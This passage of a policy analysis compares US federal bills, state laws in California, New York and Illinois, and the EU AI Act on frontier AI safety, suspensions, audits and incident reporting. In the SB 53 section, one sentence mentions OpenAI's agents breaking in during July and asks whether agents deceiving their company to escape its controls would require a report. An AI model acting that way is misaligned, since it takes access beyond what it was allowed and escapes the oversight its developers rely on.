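The clause also protects developers of any AI model, while the federal duties that would replace state law apply only above 10^26 operations. For a company just below that line, the federal government wouldn't require a catastrophic-risk report and a state couldn't. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, so it would apparently apply from enactment, up to a year before developers had to publish a federal safety framework.

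The clause would also block state rules on catastrophic risk that require a developer to provide a model or its weights for outside evaluation, or to obtain approval before release. The bill doesn't create such a check itself.

The sponsors defend preemption mainly by arguing that developers need one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. That argument is strongest for reports and audits, where several states might demand similar work in different formats. It is weaker where Congress would remove state rules without replacing them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", and the July clause does the same within its three areas.

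By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so states could add tougher rules. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to help build new models with little human involvement.

Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Letting states set tougher rules would remove much of what developers gain from a national law, and probably much of the bill's appeal to Republicans. Democrats will have enough votes to pass the bill alone in the House next year, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump would still have to sign it.

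## Proposals for courts to decide whether a release is stopped

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model immediately and defend the decision in court weeks later. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would instead require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a release. Three senators have also discussed a role for the courts but haven't published any text.

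### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico obtained a copy of the draft and reported on it on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft. Outsiders know its contents mainly through Politico.

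Anthropic says the bill represents the proposals in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026). Press reports don't give the bill's definition of a covered developer, so Baker Botts takes one from the framework. The framework covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Unlike that Act, the framework would also place its full duties on a company that met the compute and spending thresholds but sold nothing.

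Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. According to CNA, an evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Under that wording, an evaluator that noticed such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it.

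The department could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Commerce officials could not shut down a model on their own even if they found such a risk. No other federal department, agency or officer could halt a model's development, release or internal use.

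The word "imminent" could matter more than the figures. Testers might find that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, when nobody knows of anyone planning to try. The possible harm would easily exceed the threshold, but a judge might not consider it imminent. If the developer were about to publish the weights, waiting for evidence of a plot would defeat the purpose of the law.

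The June framework gave much broader grounds for stopping a model than those reported for the October bill. It presented court enforcement as one optional safeguard among several, and it would have let an agency act on any of four violations, including a developer's failure to complete its evaluation and an evaluator's lack of time or access. The agency could then fine the developer or ban it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. The agency could also act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe without having to show the risk was imminent. The October bill may punish such violations in ways other than stopping a model.

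### A bill drafted by a company it would regulate

Anthropic would have to obey this bill, and it has reasons to want limits on officials. The Pentagon banned the company in February, and the Commerce Department issued its directive in June. The reported reason for the directive, a narrow jailbreak, would probably not have met the bill's threshold. But the bill might not have prevented the directive, because the department could argue that an export control only restricts foreign access and doesn't suspend a model.

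The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* notes the conflict of interest and relays reporters' observation that the thresholds are high. No incident disclosed by the leading laboratories comes close to them. However, the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures to define a catastrophe, so the high thresholds are weak evidence that Anthropic wrote a test it could easily pass. The test also covers possible harm, so the government wouldn't have to wait for a disaster.

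Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The press reports don't give his reasons, but two differences would support his view. The FRONTIER Act would license its most important auditors, while Anthropic's bill would apparently only register them. The Act would also let the Secretary suspend a model without waiting for a judge.

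A month before the draft appeared, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations sent the Senate their minimum demands. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. Anthropic's bill would require outside evaluation, but it appears to let developers write their own safety frameworks, and it would override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports.

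That last provision is awkward for Anthropic, which said in its June framework that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. A bill that allows a model to be stopped only in a narrow emergency would be unlikely to meet that condition.

### The Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz negotiations

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people whose accounts appear in two Reuters articles, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* and, a few days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

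| Provision under discussion | Who described it |
|---|---|
| A duty of care: developers must design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks | Two Senate aides |
| The Secretary of Commerce may demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| The government may block the release of certain unsafe models | A Senate aide and a person familiar with the talks |
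| Federal courts have a role when the government wants to block a release | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| States may not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks | Two Senate aides |

Government testing has the best support, because Klobuchar said publicly that she wanted developers to work with government experts "to verify and test models". Cruz described the subject more narrowly, as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Stan reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

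Many of the other proposals let a developer follow its own weak safety plan, which a duty of care would address. But Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable". Without a standard, developers would learn what the law required only when an official or a court judged them.

The role of the courts is also unclear. Reuters reported that companies could challenge a decision to block a model, which suggests the government would act first and a judge would review the decision afterwards. If so, the senators' plan would be closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Anthropic's bill. Cruz's later call for "independent judges" could fit either design.

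The talks slowed quickly. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill the following week and that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described public concerns from Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar had acknowledged a standstill, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl's unnamed sources, instead reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold. That account is third-hand, and none of the three senators has confirmed it.

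### Two proposals built on standards and testing

Cantwell published her own framework on 7 October. According to MeriTalk, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and government and independent experts would test those systems continuously. Independent auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a covered model.

Cantwell's plan could protect the public without anyone having to prove an emergency. A judge under Anthropic's bill would ask how soon a disaster might happen, while an auditor under Cantwell's plan would check the model against a standard published in advance. If a failed audit barred the release, the plan would amount to an approval rule, with private auditors making the first decision. But the plan is an outline, and MeriTalk's account of it doesn't mention who could stop a developer that failed or what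 penalty the developer would face. NIST would also have to write good standards for dangers such as loss of control, which nobody yet measures reliably.

OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

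Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues in the line-by-line commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that automatic permission makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to an advisory one. She also objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. That would be a clear improvement, though extensions would need a firm limit to keep them from becoming a hidden veto.

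The blueprint would still guarantee the government a look at each model, which it lacks now. A company that ignored a published warning would also have trouble claiming ignorance in a later lawsuit. Khan accepts that publicity and liability may be enough for most risks, but considers them weakest against catastrophes.

### An official's order or a judge's

An official can act faster than a court, but the difference may be smaller than it seems. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in an emergency they can do so before hearing the other side. In June 1971 the government obtained such an order against the New York Times two days after the paper began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court decided the case 15 days later. Anthropic's framework suggests provisional orders or fast-tracked lawsuits for imminent risks,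 although press accounts of its bill don't mention either.

Waiting even a few hours for a court could be too long if a developer is about to publish a model's weights. A law could let the Secretary stop a release for two or three days while the department went to court. The order would then lapse unless a judge extended it. The case for acting without a judge is weaker if the developer can still withdraw the model after release.

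In principle, officials have more relevant expertise than judges. A district judge may never have seen a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen. But judges routinely decide technical disputes with the help of expert witnesses, and the Commerce Department's testing centre is small and has lost staff. Requiring the department to explain its evidence to a judge might also expose bad tests. However, a cautious judge might treat scientific uncertainty as a failure of proof, and the first evidence about a new danger will usually be uncertain.

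Courts can also review classified evidence. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin examined classified material before temporarily barring a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He thought the possible consequences of wrongly allowing publication were too grave. The case suggests that the government won't always find it hard to persuade a judge. It also shows the limits of an order against one publisher, because the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

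Secrecy is harder on the developer, which can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms on national security grounds. A federal appeals court held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. By that standard, the June directive against Anthropic looks vulnerable, because the Commerce Department never disclosed its specific concern. But a court might give the government more latitude in an emergency.

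Due process does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down dangerous mining operations immediately, because operators could seek relief afterwards and get an answer within five days. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order works the same way, but it allows about 30 days for the first decision, and the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. A shorter deadline and a neutral officer would make the order much easier to defend. So the Constitution probably doesn't require Anthropic's design for an ordinary suspension, and the choice depends more on how far Congress trusts the officials.

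Anthropic's recent experience gives some reason to distrust officials. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* reports that in March 2026 the company won a preliminary victory in a California federal court over the government's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". The case shows that courts can check an official's decision, but only after the company has borne the consequences for a while.

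Court review does not protect against an official who does too little. Under Anthropic's bill, only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and nothing in the reports suggests that an evaluator's warning would require it to ask. If the Secretary were friendly with the developer, the judge might never hear of the danger. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the department to tell lawmakers why it did not go to court after a warning.

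### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

The argument for a judge is much stronger if publishing weights counts as speech. A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens, and American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly go to court and bear the burden of proof. The Court reasoned that a censor is less sensitive to free speech than a judge because his job is to censor. Henry Monaghan's *First Amendment "Due Process"* (1970) developed this into a general argument that judges should make the final decision because they are more independent of political pressure.

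Courts have not settled whether model weights qualify as protected speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel found that export licensing of encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

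Weights look more like the DVD program than like an essay. Unlike source code, they are billions of numbers that nobody can read to learn what their author thinks. Alan Rozenshtein defends roughly this position in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). By contrast, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects much of what models produce, partly because users have a right to receive information. In 2025 *Reason* called free-speech protection for AI companies "legally ambiguous", which still seems right.

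The strength of a developer's free-speech claim against an order stopping a release may depend on the danger the model poses. If the model breaks into computers by itself, the order targets conduct. The developer would have a better claim if the model explains how to make a virus, even though the possible harm might be greater, because the order would be harder to separate from the information the model gives.

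If a court treated an order as a prior restraint, Anthropic's procedure would be easier to uphold than the FRONTIER Act's, since the government would have to make its case to a judge first. The order could still fail, because the Pentagon Papers case also involved a judge's order, and the Supreme Court refused to stop publication when the government hadn't justified the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say the disclosures would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A statute that requires imminent and severe harm comes closer to that standard than one that lets officials stop any "unsafe" model. The narrow threshold that worries safety advocates could therefore help an order against published weights hold up in court.

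### Prospects after the November elections

Even if every Senate Democrat supports a bill next year, it will need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Cruz is a possible partner. He told reporters in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. His interest in a role for judges suggests one possible compromise in which Democrats get a power to block models and Republicans get early court review.

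Democrats have not agreed on a plan of their own. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals that range from reporting duties to a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act now has 11 cosponsors from both parties.

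Senators also disagree about which committee should write the law. John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers. But Van Hollen lost the leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Lau and colleagues found that Schumer hadn't taken a position. Cruz said taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". If those committees keep it, Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, which would give her framework a better chance than a minority senator's outline normally has.

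Outside pressure has grown. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. In a September poll cited by AP, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

Trump may be a greater obstacle than the Senate. He said in September that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. In the Senate, that means 67 votes if every senator votes, 11 more than the Democrats will have.

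## California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws while Congress debates its own bills. The state laws rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Legislators in California and New York first passed stronger rules, which did not survive their governors' objections.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and versions of them modified at high cost. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol. The bill would have banned the developer from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The ban would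 also have applied to internal use, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

The developer would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable, with no official ruling on it in advance. It would have had to send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance no later than 30 days after first using or releasing the model. An attorney general who disagreed could have asked a court for an order and damages.

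The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have made the industry seat hard to fill. The board would have approved another state agency's safety guidance and its rules on compute thresholds and audits, but it would have had no power to examine a model or license a release.

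From 2026, a private auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The developer would have published a redacted report, and the attorney general could have demanded the full version. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the rules would also have faced fines, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no fines for auditors.

The largest fines were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, that means up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one. The maximum did not depend on the developer's sales or profits. These fines applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that merely failed to publish its protocol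 would not have faced them.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

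His first objection is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, but it is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. The law is easier to defend on his other ground, because he had commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in the meantime and the legislature cited it. His veto message also accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

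### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it defines a frontier developer by a threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. A frontier developer is "large" if its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

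SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The required contents and the 30-day rule for changes are much like those in the FRONTIER Act. But SB 53 doesn't allow any official to add minimum requirements to the ten subjects it lists, so the company alone chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to report only basic details, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. According to CSIS, legislators added compulsory outside audits to the bill in July 2025 and removed them before the final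 vote.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could therefore steal a frontier model without triggering a report if nobody had yet been hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of the theft itself. A California State Assembly analysis shows that the narrow definition was a deliberate concession. Amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10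 million.

California would have required OpenAI to report its agents' July break-in only if someone was injured, or if the agents had deceived the company to escape its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The final penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine for failing to publish a transparency report or report an incident, though the law requires both. The law gives no official the power to delay or withdraw a model.

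Under SB 53, employees who assess or manage critical safety risks may report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. This gives the state one source of information that the developer doesn't control. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. New York's final law has no equivalent protection.

### How New York's RAISE Act changed

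New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The version it passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited developers from deploying a model, even for their own use, if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and it let the attorney general read their safety protocols with almost no redactions.

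Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of the ban on deploying models that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, because the bill didn't define "unreasonable risk". But the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban instead of making it more specific, and replaced most of the bill with California's wording.

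| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yearly | No | No | No |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
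| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of compute cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Court orders mentioned as a remedy | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same companies as SB 53 and requires similar frameworks and transparency reports. It also defines an incident the same way, so a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

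New York's main addition is a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file an ownership statement with the office, much like the one the FRONTIER Act would require, and renew it at least every two years. After a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or false. It also divides its running costs among the large developers, so it doesn't need money from the legislature each year, whereas CAISI depends on Congress for its funding.

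The office may also write regulations and consider requiring more reports, for example on what happened after an incident. This power could matter more than the fines, because the rules can become stricter without a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's enforcement authority as broad, but under the text, it can impose only the penalties for missing or false filings and unpaid charges. The attorney general must sue to obtain the fines of up to $1 million and $3 million.

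The amendments also strengthened parts of the law. The first version defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, while the final one counts more than 50 casualties as catastrophic. Large developers must now also report on the risks of using their models internally. But the amendments removed a clause covering smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A company could therefore copy many of a frontier model's abilities into a cheaper model that the law does not cover.

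### Illinois and the question of auditors

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement California had dropped. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written before the signing, groups SB 315's main definitions with those of the other two states. The law therefore probably covers the same few companies, those with models trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million.

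Illinois also requires incident reports within 72 hours and statements of ownership like New York's. It protects whistleblowers, as California does, and requires developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Fines for later violations can reach $3 million.

The forum notes that Illinois will not license the auditors. The system can start sooner because no agency has to write licensing rules first, but developers will have more freedom to choose auditors with little experience of frontier models. By 2028 the federal government might be licensing auditors under the FRONTIER Act or a similar law. If not, Illinois will rely on unlicensed auditors, and it is unclear whether people will trust their reports.

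Two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, address the auditors themselves. Both began in 2025, and their latest versions date from September 2026. AB 1405 originally proposed a public register of AI auditors at a state agency, which would help customers check who an auditor is and let people report an auditor's misconduct. SB 813 originally proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have given developers a financial reason to seek an audit voluntarily, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

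Other states are being more cautious. Virginia passed a law this year requiring a legislative commission to study licensed auditors, after earlier versions of the bill would have begun licensing them. A Michigan bill would require audits, but CSIS did not consider it close to passing.

### What a state learns before a release

Officials in California and New York see very little before the public does. A large developer can use a model internally for months and publish the transparency report on the day it releases the model. The law does not require it to send officials a copy any earlier. If the developer publishes the weights, the state could first read about the model's dangers when it is too late to recall the files.

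The exception is that large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. In the example, officials might receive a summary in April, two months before release. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, while New York's office must agree to any change. Both texts require a summary of "any assessment", so what the state learns depends on what the developer chose to assess and how much it put in the summary.

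California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act give officials documents but no right to use a model or hold its weights, before or after release. New York's office could probably use its rulemaking power to demand safety frameworks or more detailed reports before release. It would have a much weaker case for demanding the model itself, because the power covers reporting and publishing information. In Illinois, the forum describes a check by private auditors and mentions no testing by the state. The audit is annual, so it need not coincide with a release.

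In California and New York, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a company can send a model to CAISI without first publishing a transparency report. A limited preview for business partners would count as deployment.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws that has been in force for most of 2026. In February, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI responded that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act independently for long periods.

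The dispute rests on a campaign group's accusation, not an enforcement action, but it exposes a weakness in the law. The developer writes the rule it must follow, so it has a good reason to write vaguely, and a breach of an ambiguous promise may be hard to prove in court. The ban on false statements has a similar gap because it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

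Outsiders also get little information, because California's public-records law does not cover incident reports or the summaries about internal use. The Office of Emergency Services will publish annual reports starting in January 2027, with the companies' names removed. But the attorney general must sue to collect a penalty, so any fine would become public.

The maximum total fine is unclear because the state laws don't say that each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A large developer that refused for a year to publish its framework could argue that it had committed one violation and owed California at most $1 million. If that argument succeeded, the developer would owe far less than under a federal penalty of $1 million a day, although the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the state laws may be stricter because a state could punish several violations on one day.

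### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget package. The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols* reports that supporters, including large technology companies, wanted uniform federal rules, while critics feared that consumers would lose protection. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

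The administration then tried to act without Congress. In its AI Action Plan, released the same month, it recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, and told the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether those rules interfered with the commission's work. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further limits on funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

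An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The administration needs a judge to strike the statute down, or a federal law or regulation that overrides it. The Federal Communications Commission has authority over telephones, broadcasting and similar services, and it would have to explain why that authority extends to safety plans for AI models. Threats to funding may work better, because a governor might rather weaken a law than lose money for broadband. But Congress decides the conditions on federal grants, and a state could sue if an agency added its own.

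The order's main legal theory is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The Court held that the law was not unconstitutional merely because it mostly affected farmers in other states. SB 53 also treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike, which helps California defend it.

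Free speech may be a better ground for challenging SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and other disputed content. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish opinions about catastrophic risk. California would answer that test results and security practices are facts about a product. In December 2025, xAI made a compelled-speech argument against a separate California law on training data, so courts may clarify the question without a federal lawsuit against SB 53.

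Congress could settle the matter more directly with a preemption clause like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

### Whether states can supervise frontier developers

The three statutes so far provide only limited support for opponents of state regulation, who argue that a model is a national product and that 50 sets of rules would burden developers without making anyone safer. The statutes share most of their definitions, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and they have largely used it that way. A company could write one framework for all three states and follow the 72-hour deadline everywhere. The burden could still grow, because Illinois has added audits and New York's office can add reports.

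A stronger objection is that states lack the expertise. Federal agencies hold the classified knowledge that some tests need. SB 53 doesn't fund a technical staff for the Office of Emergency Services, which has to judge whether a company's account of a loss of control makes sense. New York could use its charges on developers to pay for specialists, but its office would be competing for them with the companies it supervises. The lack of expertise matters less for the current laws than it would for state testing, because an official can see without a security clearance that a company has missed a deadline or failed to publish a framework.

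Supporters of state laws reply that, in practice, the alternative is no binding rules at all. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, complained after the 2024 veto that developers would "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" while Congress remained paralysed, Legal Dive reported. His argument is supported by the fact that Congress still has not passed a frontier AI statute more than two years later. CSIS adds that states can try out different rules and show Congress what works, citing the failure of the strictest bills and the passage of moderate ones. Those outcomes show which rules are politically possible, but not whether they reduce risk.

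States have leverage over the companies. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, so the state's courts can reach them easily. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, thought developers were unlikely to withdraw from New York, because it has the third-largest state economy in the country. But an industry this important to a state's economy also has influence over its politicians. Both governors moved the law towards what developers were already doing, and according to SB 53, the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before it passed. The law makes this practice compulsory and punishes companies that lie about their frameworks or ignore them.

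A state that wanted a model tested before release could require the developer to submit it to CAISI or a qualified private evaluator and send the state the results. The state would then need much less expertise of its own, although CAISI would have to agree to do the work.

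## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the kind of public body that the American states lack. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can demand access to a frontier model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but they don't guarantee officials access to a model before its release.

The EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in June 2024. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 includes the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

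### How a model comes to carry "systemic risk"

A company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market is a "provider", even if it is based in California. All providers have some basic duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that publishing the weights does not exempt a provider from these additional duties.

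A model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

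The Commission must also change the threshold when technical progress makes it outdated. It can raise or lower the threshold, whereas officials could only raise the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due before the model exists. The provider can argue in the notice that its model is an exception. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties end when it decides. If it disagrees, those duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that ignored them while waiting for an answer could face a fine.

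Providers of designated models can ask for a reassessment after six months if they have new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

A firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This rule comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, but it is much clearer than the equivalent wording in S. 2938.

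### From a request for documents to a recall

Article 91 lets the Commission start by requesting the records that providers must already keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, without first finding the provider's answers insufficient. The Commission may request access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

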